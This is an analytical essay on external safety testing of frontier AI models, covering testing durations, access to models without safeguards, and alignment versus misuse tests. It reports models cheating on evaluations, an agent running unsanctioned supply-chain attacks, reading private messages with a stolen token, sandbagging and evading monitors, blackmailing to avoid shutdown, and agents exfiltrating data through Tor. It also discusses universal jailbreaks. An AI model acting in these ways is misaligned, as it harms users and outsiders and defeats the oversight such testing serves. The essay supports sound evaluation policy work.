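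Auditors in other fields also check only a sample, and this works better when they choose it themselves. Six people who can open any record in a company's risk files can follow up any suspicious result, and staff who don't know where the evaluators will look next have a reason to keep all their records in order. If the company selects the models, dates and employees, additional evaluators would mostly study more closely what it had already agreed to show. A larger team would help in either case, but OpenAI's assessors would gain more from choosing freely what to examine.

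Krell's test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. Until it does, he would treat the findings as those of a pilot. Brundage and colleagues would also combine several specialist organisations, so that no single team has to understand biology, security and company governance. OpenAI's four assessors are a step in this direction, but their first assignments concentrate on alignment and monitoring, and none is assigned to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

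## How long testing must last

Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long for an outside assessment. Evaluators who test a model shortly before release have more often had between three days and four weeks. The published figures for these periods measure three different things:

- Access is the time during which an evaluator can use the model.
- Active testing is the time the evaluator's staff spend on the work.
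- Calendar time runs from the evaluator's first access to the model's release.

METR, for example, received a first checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before the release. It shared preliminary results after 22 days, and its evaluation took three weeks in all.

### The record since 2024

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is a public list of testing periods. miclchen compiled it with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, made spot checks and corrections, and advises readers to consult the original documents. Some of those documents give precise dates, including OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1, a series of models that reason at length before answering, and METR's log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. Rows that cite only miclchen are less certain than the others.

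| Model and release | Evaluator | Access | Active testing | First access to release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 Sept 2024 | METR | From 3 Sept; early version from 26 Aug | Until 9 Sept | 9 days; early version 17 | OpenAI |
| o1-mini, 12 Sept 2024 | METR | From 28 Aug | Until 9 Sept | 15 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | Not given | Not given | OpenAI |
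| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not given | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Not given | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | METR | From 10 July | Three weeks | 28 days | OpenAI for testing; miclchen for dates |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sept 2025 | UK AISI | From 22 Sept | Less than a week | 7 days | Charnock and colleagues for testing; miclchen for dates |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 2025 | METR | From 4 Nov | Two weeks | Not given | METR |
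| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | UK AISI | Not given | 8 days from 13 Nov | At least 11 days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | CAISI | One week | Included at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Not given | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Not given | Not given | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | CAISI | One week | Not given | Not given | miclchen |
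| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | Apollo Research | From 24 Jan | Not given | 12 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not given | 8 days | Not given | miclchen |

These periods may not be typical, because many developers have used outside testers without publishing how long the testers had. The list ends with GPT-5.5, so it does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and described the versions it had received, but gave no dates.

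Some outside testers have had much longer. The experts who red-teamed GPT-4o began in early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch. Those who red-teamed o1 began in early August, about three weeks before METR did. But both groups worked with a series of unfinished versions, so we can't tell from these dates how long anyone had with the released model.

UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, the shortest period in the table. By the institute's own estimates, that is too short for expert red-teaming.

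### What evaluators do with the time

Evaluators can prepare some tests before they get access to the model, but other work has to wait until they have seen which tests are too easy for it and which tools it uses badly. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, build custom scaffolding or re-run failed tests. They can find obvious vulnerabilities and estimate roughly what the model can do. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the experiments it wanted would take too long.

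New tests can also be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp described a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said his company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. An extra week with the model would not help much, because the evaluator would need the money and the finished test before that week began.

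Elicitation depends more directly on time with the model. METR had o1-preview for six days before its testing ended. With basic scaffolding, the model did worse than models already available to the public. After METR adapted the scaffolding slightly, partly by letting the model choose among several options at each step, the model performed about as well as the best public model. Only a small proportion of the remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits. METR therefore could not say with confidence how capable the model might become with further work, which a developer most needs to know when deciding whether the model is close to a threshold.

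Evaluators also need time to find faults in their own tests. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its first estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR's staff then read failed runs and found seven problematic tasks, some of which required tools the model did not have. Without those tasks, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes.

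Cheating can inflate scores. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as possible cheating, and METR's staff read the flagged runs and confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as successes would have made the estimate about an hour longer. None of these corrections changed METR's conclusion that the model posed low risk, but METR could not have known that before checking.

### How many runs a rare failure takes

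The time needed for repeated runs is easier to calculate. Suppose a model deletes a user's files once in every 1,000 attempts at a certain task. If the runs are independent, a tester's chance of seeing this at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999^*n*. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 runs, or six days at 500 runs a day.

A tester with three days would complete 1,500 runs and have a 78% chance of seeing the failure. If the failure occurred once in 10,000 runs, the tester would need about 30,000 runs, or 60 days, for a 95% chance of seeing it. After release, if users gave the model a million of these tasks a day, a failure that rare would happen about 100 times daily.

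The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. METR used a monitor to search GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's written reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. In an earlier trial, the monitor caught 79% of artificial examples. If a tester's software caught 79% of real failures, testing for the one-in-1,000 failure would require about 3,800 runs instead of 3,000 and take nearly eight days instead of six.

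However, a given number of runs doesn't take a fixed number of days, because a computer can carry out many runs at once. An evaluator with enough computing power could finish 3,000 short runs in an afternoon. For this kind of testing, a guaranteed number of runs would protect evaluators better than a guaranteed number of days. The number of days matters more for work that people have to do, such as designing tests and reading suspicious results.

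### Rate limits and changes of checkpoint

According to Axios, researchers often share a single connection to a model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. If four teams divided 500 runs a day equally, each would get 125, and the six-day test would take 24 days. OpenAI limited the rate at which Apollo could use GPT-5 with its internal reasoning visible. Slow access also kept METR from precisely comparing o1-preview with other models on AI research tasks.

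Evaluators can lose even more time when a checkpoint changes late. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November. On 11 November, it learned that it should treat the second version as final. On 12 November, it learned that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

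METR collected almost all the results in its final report after that warning. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists 19 November as the publication date, so METR had at most one of the nominal two weeks to collect them. The earlier days were still useful, because METR could practise on the first versions and study their failures. But calling this a two-week test of the final model would be misleading.

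A model can also change considerably just before release. In OpenAI's tests of o1-preview, a near-final version solved 26.7% of high-school-level hacking tasks and 2.5% of professional-level ones, while the final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. Neither version reached the company's threshold for medium risk, but if the near-final version had been just below it, the improvement could have changed the decision about which safeguards the model needed.

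Starting earlier therefore gives evaluators more time, but the model they test may differ more from the released one, a drawback of long tests that Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. Developers could address this by letting evaluators begin on an early checkpoint and also guaranteeing them a shorter period, perhaps five business days, with the final version. The shorter period would restart if the developer changed the model or found a serious bug. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it would have restarted on 12 November.

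### Reports of shorter tests

In April 2025, the Financial Times cited eight people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarized the newspaper's findings that staff and outside groups had recently had only days for their evaluations and that OpenAI was also devoting fewer resources to the work. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* compared this with six months for GPT-4. A current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

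When Obsolete, a newsletter on AI, asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, which puts automated tests first. Automation justifies some reduction in testing time, since a company can run a large set of questions overnight. It saves less of the time people spend inventing tests or working out why a model failed. With automation, a short test is adequate only if OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group asks for slower work by experts when a model needs it.

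OpenAI gave METR more time to test GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. In early 2025, METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 and ran what OpenAI called "quick experiments". It then had two to three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, and three weeks with GPT-5. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access and better methods had allowed a "more meaningful evaluation" of GPT-5 than of past models. This does not refute the Financial Times report, which came before GPT-5 and also covered OpenAI's own staff. But it shows that a developer under commercial pressure can choose to give an evaluator more time.

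By July 2026, some evaluators were complaining again, telling Axios that they were getting far less time to study models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Because they were anonymous, their claims are hard to check against particular releases. UK AISI had three days with Claude Opus 4.6 and SecureBio had eight with GPT-5.5, which is consistent with the complaints, but too few testing periods are on record for 2026 to establish a trend.

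Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies provide access voluntarily, evaluators "have to stay on their good side". He attributed short tests, limited access and expensive benchmarks to this dependence, which is plausible. An evaluator who refuses a three-day test may get no access at all, but accepting it lets the company announce that outsiders have tested the model. It would help if evaluators stated in each report how long they had and what they left out for lack of time.

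### Twenty business days or thirty days

The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most external evaluations, while Executive Order 14409 lets the American government have a model for up to 30 days. If the 30 days are calendar days, they include 20 to 22 business days, so the longest American review would be about as long as the usual European minimum.

Few of the tests in the table come close to either figure. METR had 28 days, or 20 business days, between its first access to GPT-5 and the model's release, but its work took only three weeks. Every other recorded period is shorter. The Code allows exceptions, but if nearly every release were an exception, the figure would no longer describe normal practice.

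A minimum testing period lets evaluators plan, but it can be too long for a small update. AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations that miclchen quotes, therefore describes 20 business days as often necessary for "substantially novel systems". A company would then have to give evaluators the full period for a new flagship model but could justify less for a cheaper version of an old one.

A maximum testing period protects developers, who can set a launch date without worrying that a reviewer will keep asking for another week. But a maximum cannot make testing adequate unless the company must also give reviewers a minimum amount of time.

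Neither figure includes the number of testers. Charnock and colleagues assume that staffing stays the same, so that a longer period means more expert hours, but in practice staffing may vary. Two people working for 20 days provide 40 days of labour, while five people working for ten days provide 50. The larger team might also finish in time for the developer to fix what it found, although more staff would not speed up some steps, such as waiting for the results of one experiment before designing the next.

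### Whether longer tests find more

Charnock and colleagues argue for longer tests mainly because of what evaluators could do with the extra days. Measuring the benefit directly would require the same team to test the same model for different lengths of time. The available evidence is less direct, and some of it concerns the number of runs rather than testing time.

OpenAI gives an example in its GPT-5 system card. ChatGPT agent, an earlier system that could carry out tasks with a computer, failed all 16 attempts to gain higher privileges on a small simulated network, but succeeded once when OpenAI later gave it 30 attempts at the same scenario. OpenAI attributed the better score to the larger number of trials. If the true success rate was one in 30, 16 attempts would all fail 58% of the time, so the original result was weak evidence that the system could not do the task. But OpenAI classed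 the scenario as light, so the later success did not reveal a severe danger.

METR's work on o1-preview is better evidence of how testing time affects results. The model's performance was still improving after a small amount of work on its scaffolding, and METR believed that its results underestimated what people could achieve with more computing power or a little further training. Another week of work would probably have produced higher scores, but METR did not have the time.

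Doubling the length of an evaluation may not double what it reveals. When METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to 32 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) on each attempt at a task, most of the benefit came within the first 5 million. This finding is about the length of individual attempts, so it is only indirect evidence about how long an evaluation should last.

Longer testing may not help at all if the tests are unsuitable. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. It estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error, when it discarded the runs with cheating. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. More runs of the same tasks would have produced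 more cheating, so METR would have needed time to build tasks on which the model could not cheat.

Repeated testing also reveals less if a model can recognize tests, since it could behave well in all 3,000 runs and differently with users. In connection with GPT-5.6 Sol, METR noted that evaluators cannot tell from traditional pre-deployment testing whether later models are merely getting better at evading a company's monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

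Evaluators could, with little extra work, learn much more about whether longer tests change their conclusions. During a 20-day test, they could record their provisional conclusions after five and ten days, then publish how those conclusions had changed by the end. They would need to do this for several models, since a single test in which nothing changed would prove little. If the later days rarely changed a conclusion, developers would have a good argument for shorter tests of similar models. If they often did, a company would find it hard to defend giving evaluators only three days.

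## Whether testers must see the model without its safeguards

Extra days help a tester very little if the model refuses every dangerous request. A developer needs to know both what the model could do if its safeguards failed and how likely they are to fail, which require different tests. According to a report by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), companies' frameworks typically have one stage for assessing capabilities and another for assessing safeguards, and outsiders can help with either.

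### An example with 200 test runs

Suppose a tester asks two models to carry out a harmful task 200 times each with all safeguards on, and neither ever succeeds. Each model's true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. A model may also have failed because it can't do the task, or because it can but refuses.

The tester then repeats the runs without safeguards. Model A still fails all 200 times, but Model B succeeds 120 times, a difference that did not show up in the runs with safeguards. Someone who defeated Model A's safeguards would get little help with this task, while someone who defeated Model B's would have a tool that works 60% of the time.

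Suppose also that Model B's safeguards fail once in every 100 attempts. Its overall success rate would be 1% of 60%, or 0.6%, so a tester would have a 30% chance of seeing no successes in 200 runs with the safeguards on. But if people tried to misuse the model 1,000 times a day, about six attempts would succeed.

Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly any request, other attackers can copy it, and the success rate could climb towards 60%. A tester who had seen only the protected model would not know the rate could go that high.

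### Why a test of the unprotected model is incomplete

A hypothetical third model, C, also succeeds 120 times in 200 without safeguards. Specialists need weeks to defeat Model C's safeguards but only ten minutes to defeat Model B's. The two models would get the same score in a test without safeguards, although Model B is much more dangerous to release.

Safeguards differ widely in how long they withstand attack. UK AISI got past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, but the time its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. A few hours' work would deter a casual user, but probably not an organised group. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended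 systems. New attacks like this can make a good safeguard test result out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

Some weaknesses exist only in the complete product, so testing the model outside it would miss them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. CAISI's staff found two software flaws but at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

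Testers also need the ordinary release version to check how it handles ambiguous requests, since a helpful-only model answers them all. For this purpose, Scale AI, a data company, developed 600 questions about chemistry work that could have both good and harmful uses. Its partner was CAISI, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dual-use. Answering was not always a mistake, because many such questions have legitimate purposes. But the researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, and did not find that pattern.

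UK AISI's tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, show that testing a model without its safeguards can leave much unresolved. With safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the target research systems in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168, so an attacker who got past the safeguards could afford many attempts.

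But AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that these results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. The simulated network also had no security team to respond to the attack, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The results suggest that much depends on OpenAI's cyber safeguards, but the test did not measure how well they work.

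### What each form of access can establish

Charnock and colleagues classify access by how far a tester can see into a model. With black-box access, testers can only send the model text and read what comes back. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and some ability to train it further. White-box access gives a full view of the internal workings. These categories don't depend on safeguards, so a tester can have black-box access to a model without any safeguards.

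Testing a helpful-only model is the most direct way to measure capability, because trained refusals no longer hide what the model can do. Testers can also turn off the classifiers, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. They learn most by comparing versions with and without each safeguard. Suppose a helpful-only model answers 190 of 200 harmful requests, while the release version answers 40 with its classifiers off and 2 with them on. Trained refusals then prevent 150 answers, and the classifiers block 38 of the remaining 40.

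Seeing a model's reasoning helps testers explain why it failed a task. If the reasoning reaches the correct answer and the final reply leaves it out, the model has the ability but is withholding it. Testers also need the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, because a model told to avoid a subject can appear ignorant of it.

Log-probabilities make rare behaviour easier to measure. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and log-probabilities are the logarithms of those probabilities. Suppose a tester asks a model to reply "yes" or "no" to a request for help with an attack. If it replies "no" 100 times, the tester can conclude only that the chance of a "yes" is probably below 3%. The log-probabilities would give the actual chance, perhaps 0.2%, from one query. They are less useful for long answers, because a model could word the same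 dangerous plan in countless ways.

Fine-tuning a model shows whether its safeguards survive further training, and it can bring out abilities that prompts alone do not. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering the training data of protein models with openly published weights was an effective safeguard, but that it did not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads a model with open weights can retrain it, so testers have to assume that its safeguards can be removed.

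Activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text, may reveal things that its answers do not. Researchers can use them to look for signs that a model is lying or underperforming on purpose. White-box testers can also search for hidden behaviour using gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output. A backdoor, for example, makes a model misbehave only when it encounters a particular trigger, which a black-box tester would have to guess.

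The evidence for white-box methods comes mainly from open models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had yet piloted these methods on a closed model. Goodfire's study of the internal activity of OpenAI's models may begin to change that.

### Access levels and the AEF-1 standard

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by combining these forms of access with information and testing time. They match the levels, in order, to the EU Code's grades of "appropriate". Each level includes everything in the one before.

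| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, visible reasoning and the option to turn classifiers off | System prompt, outline of training topics, summary of internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over how the model selects its words, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Settings for tools and data access, detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
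| AL3 | Full access to activations, gradients and classifiers, and fine-tuning towards goals the tester defines | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

AL1, the lowest level, already includes access to an unprotected model. Charnock and colleagues base this partly on the Code's rules for monitoring a model after release, which require companies to give external evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. They argue that providing it before release would carry similar costs and security risks. Their reading is sensible, but the Code requires such access before release only where it is appropriate, and they accept that people may disagree about what "appropriate" means.

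Most outside tests on record are too short to meet AL1. A company that supplied a helpful-only model for a week would meet the standard for model access but fall three weeks short of the standard for time. The levels are therefore more useful for describing each part of an arrangement than for grading the whole, and Charnock and colleagues allow companies to mix them.

They also consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, because they think it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that existing technical and legal safeguards could address most of the remaining risks. Developers have already provided fine-tuning, log-probabilities and control over how a model selects its words, but in separate cases, and it would still be unusual for an evaluator to receive all three before a single release.

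The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard of 2025 takes another approach and sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. In the passage that Charnock and colleagues quote, it calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends that evaluators receive the following, where relevant:

- system prompts
- information about the training process and data
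- the results of the developer's own tests
- known vulnerabilities

If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the Forum recommends that evaluators be able to do so too.

Under AEF-1, the access a tester needs depends on the claim being tested. A company that says its model cannot help someone build a weapon would have to give testers a version that does not refuse. If it says instead that its filters block such requests, testers would need the model with those filters on. This makes more sense than requiring the same access for every test. But a developer and an evaluator may disagree about what access is "sufficient". Charnock and colleagues say that neither AEF-1 nor the Code explains exactly when each form of access is necessary.

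### Government tests without safeguards

Government testers already work with models that lack full safeguards. CAISI says developers frequently supply it with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, as its May 2026 agreements allow. UK AISI can disable developers' cyber filters because it is a trusted testing partner. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given both organizations several versions of their safeguards, and details such as known weaknesses, so that testers could attack the safeguards more effectively. Other evaluators get less consistent access, according to Charnock and colleagues.

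Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, UK AISI tested the model without its cyber classifiers to see whether it would exceed the limits of a hacking test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that the institute turned the classifiers off because OpenAI built them to block this kind of activity. With the classifiers on, a run without an attack could have meant either that the model had not attempted one or that the classifiers had stopped it.

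UK AISI had other language models simulate the whole environment, so GPT-6 Astra could not affect any real system. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The targets were outside the scope of the task. When the institute rewrote the instructions to state the limits more clearly, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

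Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to prevent this behavior, so the 29.2% doesn't estimate how often the public version would do it. UK AISI also warned that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. Even so, the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol gave OpenAI a reason to check its safeguards especially carefully, and OpenAI could have missed that reason if testers had used only the protected model.

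### Theft, misuse and staff time

Developers worry that deeper access could expose their designs. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture, and someone with activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct some of its weights. Evaluators who work for several companies could also carry knowledge from one to another without meaning to. These are good reasons to be careful with grey-box and white-box access, but much weaker reasons to withhold a helpful-only model, which testers can use through an ordinary interface.

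For deeper access, Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions that other industries already use. A company can give evaluators temporary accounts, limit them to the information they need, record what they open, and have them examine the most sensitive material on site. Secure enclaves (protected computing environments) could eventually let outsiders run tests without seeing the underlying secrets, but they still require everyone involved to be online at once.

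Misuse is a more serious concern with unprotected models. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, or leak a way to defeat a safeguard. Screening, confidentiality agreements and activity logs reduce this risk, but they do not protect against a model that acts outside its instructions while an honest evaluator is testing it.

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing AI agents with the cyber classifiers turned off and access to the open internet, to match what a capable attacker would have. On 28 July, its monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations that were not part of their task.

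UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reported that the institute had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and reconsidered how it designed them. The institute could then resume most of its work.

The incident shows that testing a model without its safeguards can harm outsiders, but it is a better reason to contain such tests than to abandon them. Testers can cut off internet access and still leave the safeguards off, as UK AISI did for Zero Energy. This makes some tests less realistic, since real attackers have internet access. An evaluator who needs a live connection to answer a particular question should have to show why a simulation would not be enough.

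Other organisations are adopting similar controls. On 16 October, three American agencies published voluntary practices for training and testing advanced AI systems, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise organisations to let AI agents connect only to approved addresses, to test the controls in advance, and to start or resume work only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. In August, OpenAI had said it would recommend security controls to outside testers for higher-risk evaluations.

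These precautions take up staff time, and the staff may have little experience with them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that each company appoint one person to coordinate an evaluation, and that companies and evaluators adopt common standards so they can negotiate terms faster. A developer that already has a helpful-only version for its own tests should have only modest extra work, mostly arranging secure access to it. Preparing white-box access would take considerably more work, so a company with few people to spare could reasonably reserve it for the models that worry it most.

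## Whether tests must cover alignment as well as misuse

A helpful-only model lets testers measure what a malicious user could get from it. It is less suitable for testing whether the release version lies to users or exceeds its instructions, because the training that makes that version refuse harmful requests may also change its other behavior. For those questions, testers need a model trained like the release version. They also need different scenarios and must interpret the results differently.

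### How the two kinds of test differ

In a misuse test, the tester poses as a malicious user and tries to get as much harmful help from the model as possible. A single success can show that the model has a dangerous ability. In an alignment test, the tester gives the model a legitimate task and a reason to break a rule, then counts how often the model breaks it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an alignment test based on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI chose the hardest exercises and planted a second copy, much easier to reach, in nearby software that the model had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted software in 55.4% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned exercise 1.3% of the time.

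Breaking into the planted software counts as a failure here, but the same actions would count as evidence of skill in a misuse test. Testers who work harder on a misuse test get closer to measuring the model's full ability. In an alignment test, putting more pressure on the model may produce more misbehaviour, but it also makes the scenario less like ordinary use.

### Which organisations test for alignment

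Developers test for both alignment and misuse, though they often have firmer rules for misuse. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, being deceptive is not enough for a model to reach a High or Critical threshold.

UK AISI also tests for both misuse and alignment. It tests models' hacking ability, and it places them in a simulated AI company to check whether they sabotage safety research. It found no unprompted sabotage by GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research, which specialises in alignment, tested Astra before its release in six scenarios for strategic deception and sabotage.

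CAISI's agreements with developers focus on capabilities and security, and the benchmark under Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking. The EU Code, by contrast, requires companies to assess loss of control and a model's tendencies. In the White House accord of September 2026, six American companies voluntarily pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and values, NPR reported.

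### The case for requiring both

A model can do harm without a malicious user. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. In one, a user asked the model to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without the user's authorisation. The user's request was not malicious, so there was no reason for a misuse filter to block it.

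Misuse tests also depend on alignment, because they assume that the model is trying to do well. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, will seem less dangerous than it is. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to sandbag, could avoid detection by the company's monitors.

A later model may have done this without instructions. On OpenAI's broader biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz thought the best explanation was that the model detected the tests and was effectively sandbagging. The evaluators used different tests, which could also explain the disagreement. A government that tests only for misuse would have no good way to tell which explanation is right.

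Finally, misalignment matters more as models become more capable. A tendency to ignore limits is a nuisance in a model that can barely write a script. OpenAI says Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, so the same tendency in Astra could cause serious damage.

### The case for limiting required tests to misuse

Opponents of mandatory alignment tests can point to the weakness of the methods. In July 2025, UK AISI criticised many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and encouraging exaggerated conclusions. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, AISI compared them to studies from the 1970s in which researchers were too quick to believe that chimpanzees had learned sign language. In one well-known test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a user's affair to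 avoid being shut down, but researchers had repeatedly adjusted the scenario to close off the model's other options. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended the method as a way to show people what the risks look like.

Testers have since answered part of this criticism. Apollo ran one of its Astra scenarios 10,000 times and added 20,000 control runs. According to OpenAI's system card, UK AISI found malicious behaviour by Astra in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. These are proper experiments, and their results can help developers word instructions.

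More seriously, different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. Financial Express's *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* compared OpenAI's favourable results for Astra with UK AISI's simulation of a supply-chain attack, in which Astra did much worse than its predecessor. UK AISI's test is the exception among six of the tests the three organisations ran.

| Misbehaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
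|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a warning, such as "access denied" | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking the planted software in ExploitGym | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Falsifying data labels | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completing a simulated supply-chain attack outside the task's scope | UK AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

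Part of the difference may be that Astra is the better hacker, so it would complete more attacks than Sol even if both models attempted them equally often. The scenarios also differ, and a model may have learned to respect one kind of boundary but not another. Whatever the cause, an official who relied only on OpenAI's tests would have concluded that Astra was safer than Sol, and one who relied only on UK AISI's tests would have concluded the opposite.

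Regulators would also need to decide how much misbehaviour is too much, since there is no widely accepted limit. In the simulation of staff coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. Astra's rate was 0.063%, or about 630 flags per million tasks. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model did in those cases and whether anyone could reverse it.

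Passing alignment tests could also create false confidence. When OpenAI launched Astra, it claimed the model was "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, objected that the model could pass many of the published tests without being aligned. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of failures does not establish reliability in other settings. If passing were a legal condition of release, many people would take a pass as an official assurance of safety and never read that warning.

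These are strong reasons not to set a pass mark yet, but weaker reasons to make alignment tests optional, because a regulator that does not require them will know even less about how a model behaves.

### Evaluation awareness and the 1% result

The hardest problem for alignment tests is evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in all of them. Testers will see its usual behaviour only in the other 20%, so they will observe misbehaviour in 5% of that 20%, or 1% of all tests. In general, if *p* is the real rate of misbehaviour and *a* is the share of tests that the model recognises, the observed rate is *p* × (1 − *a*). Running more tests would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%.

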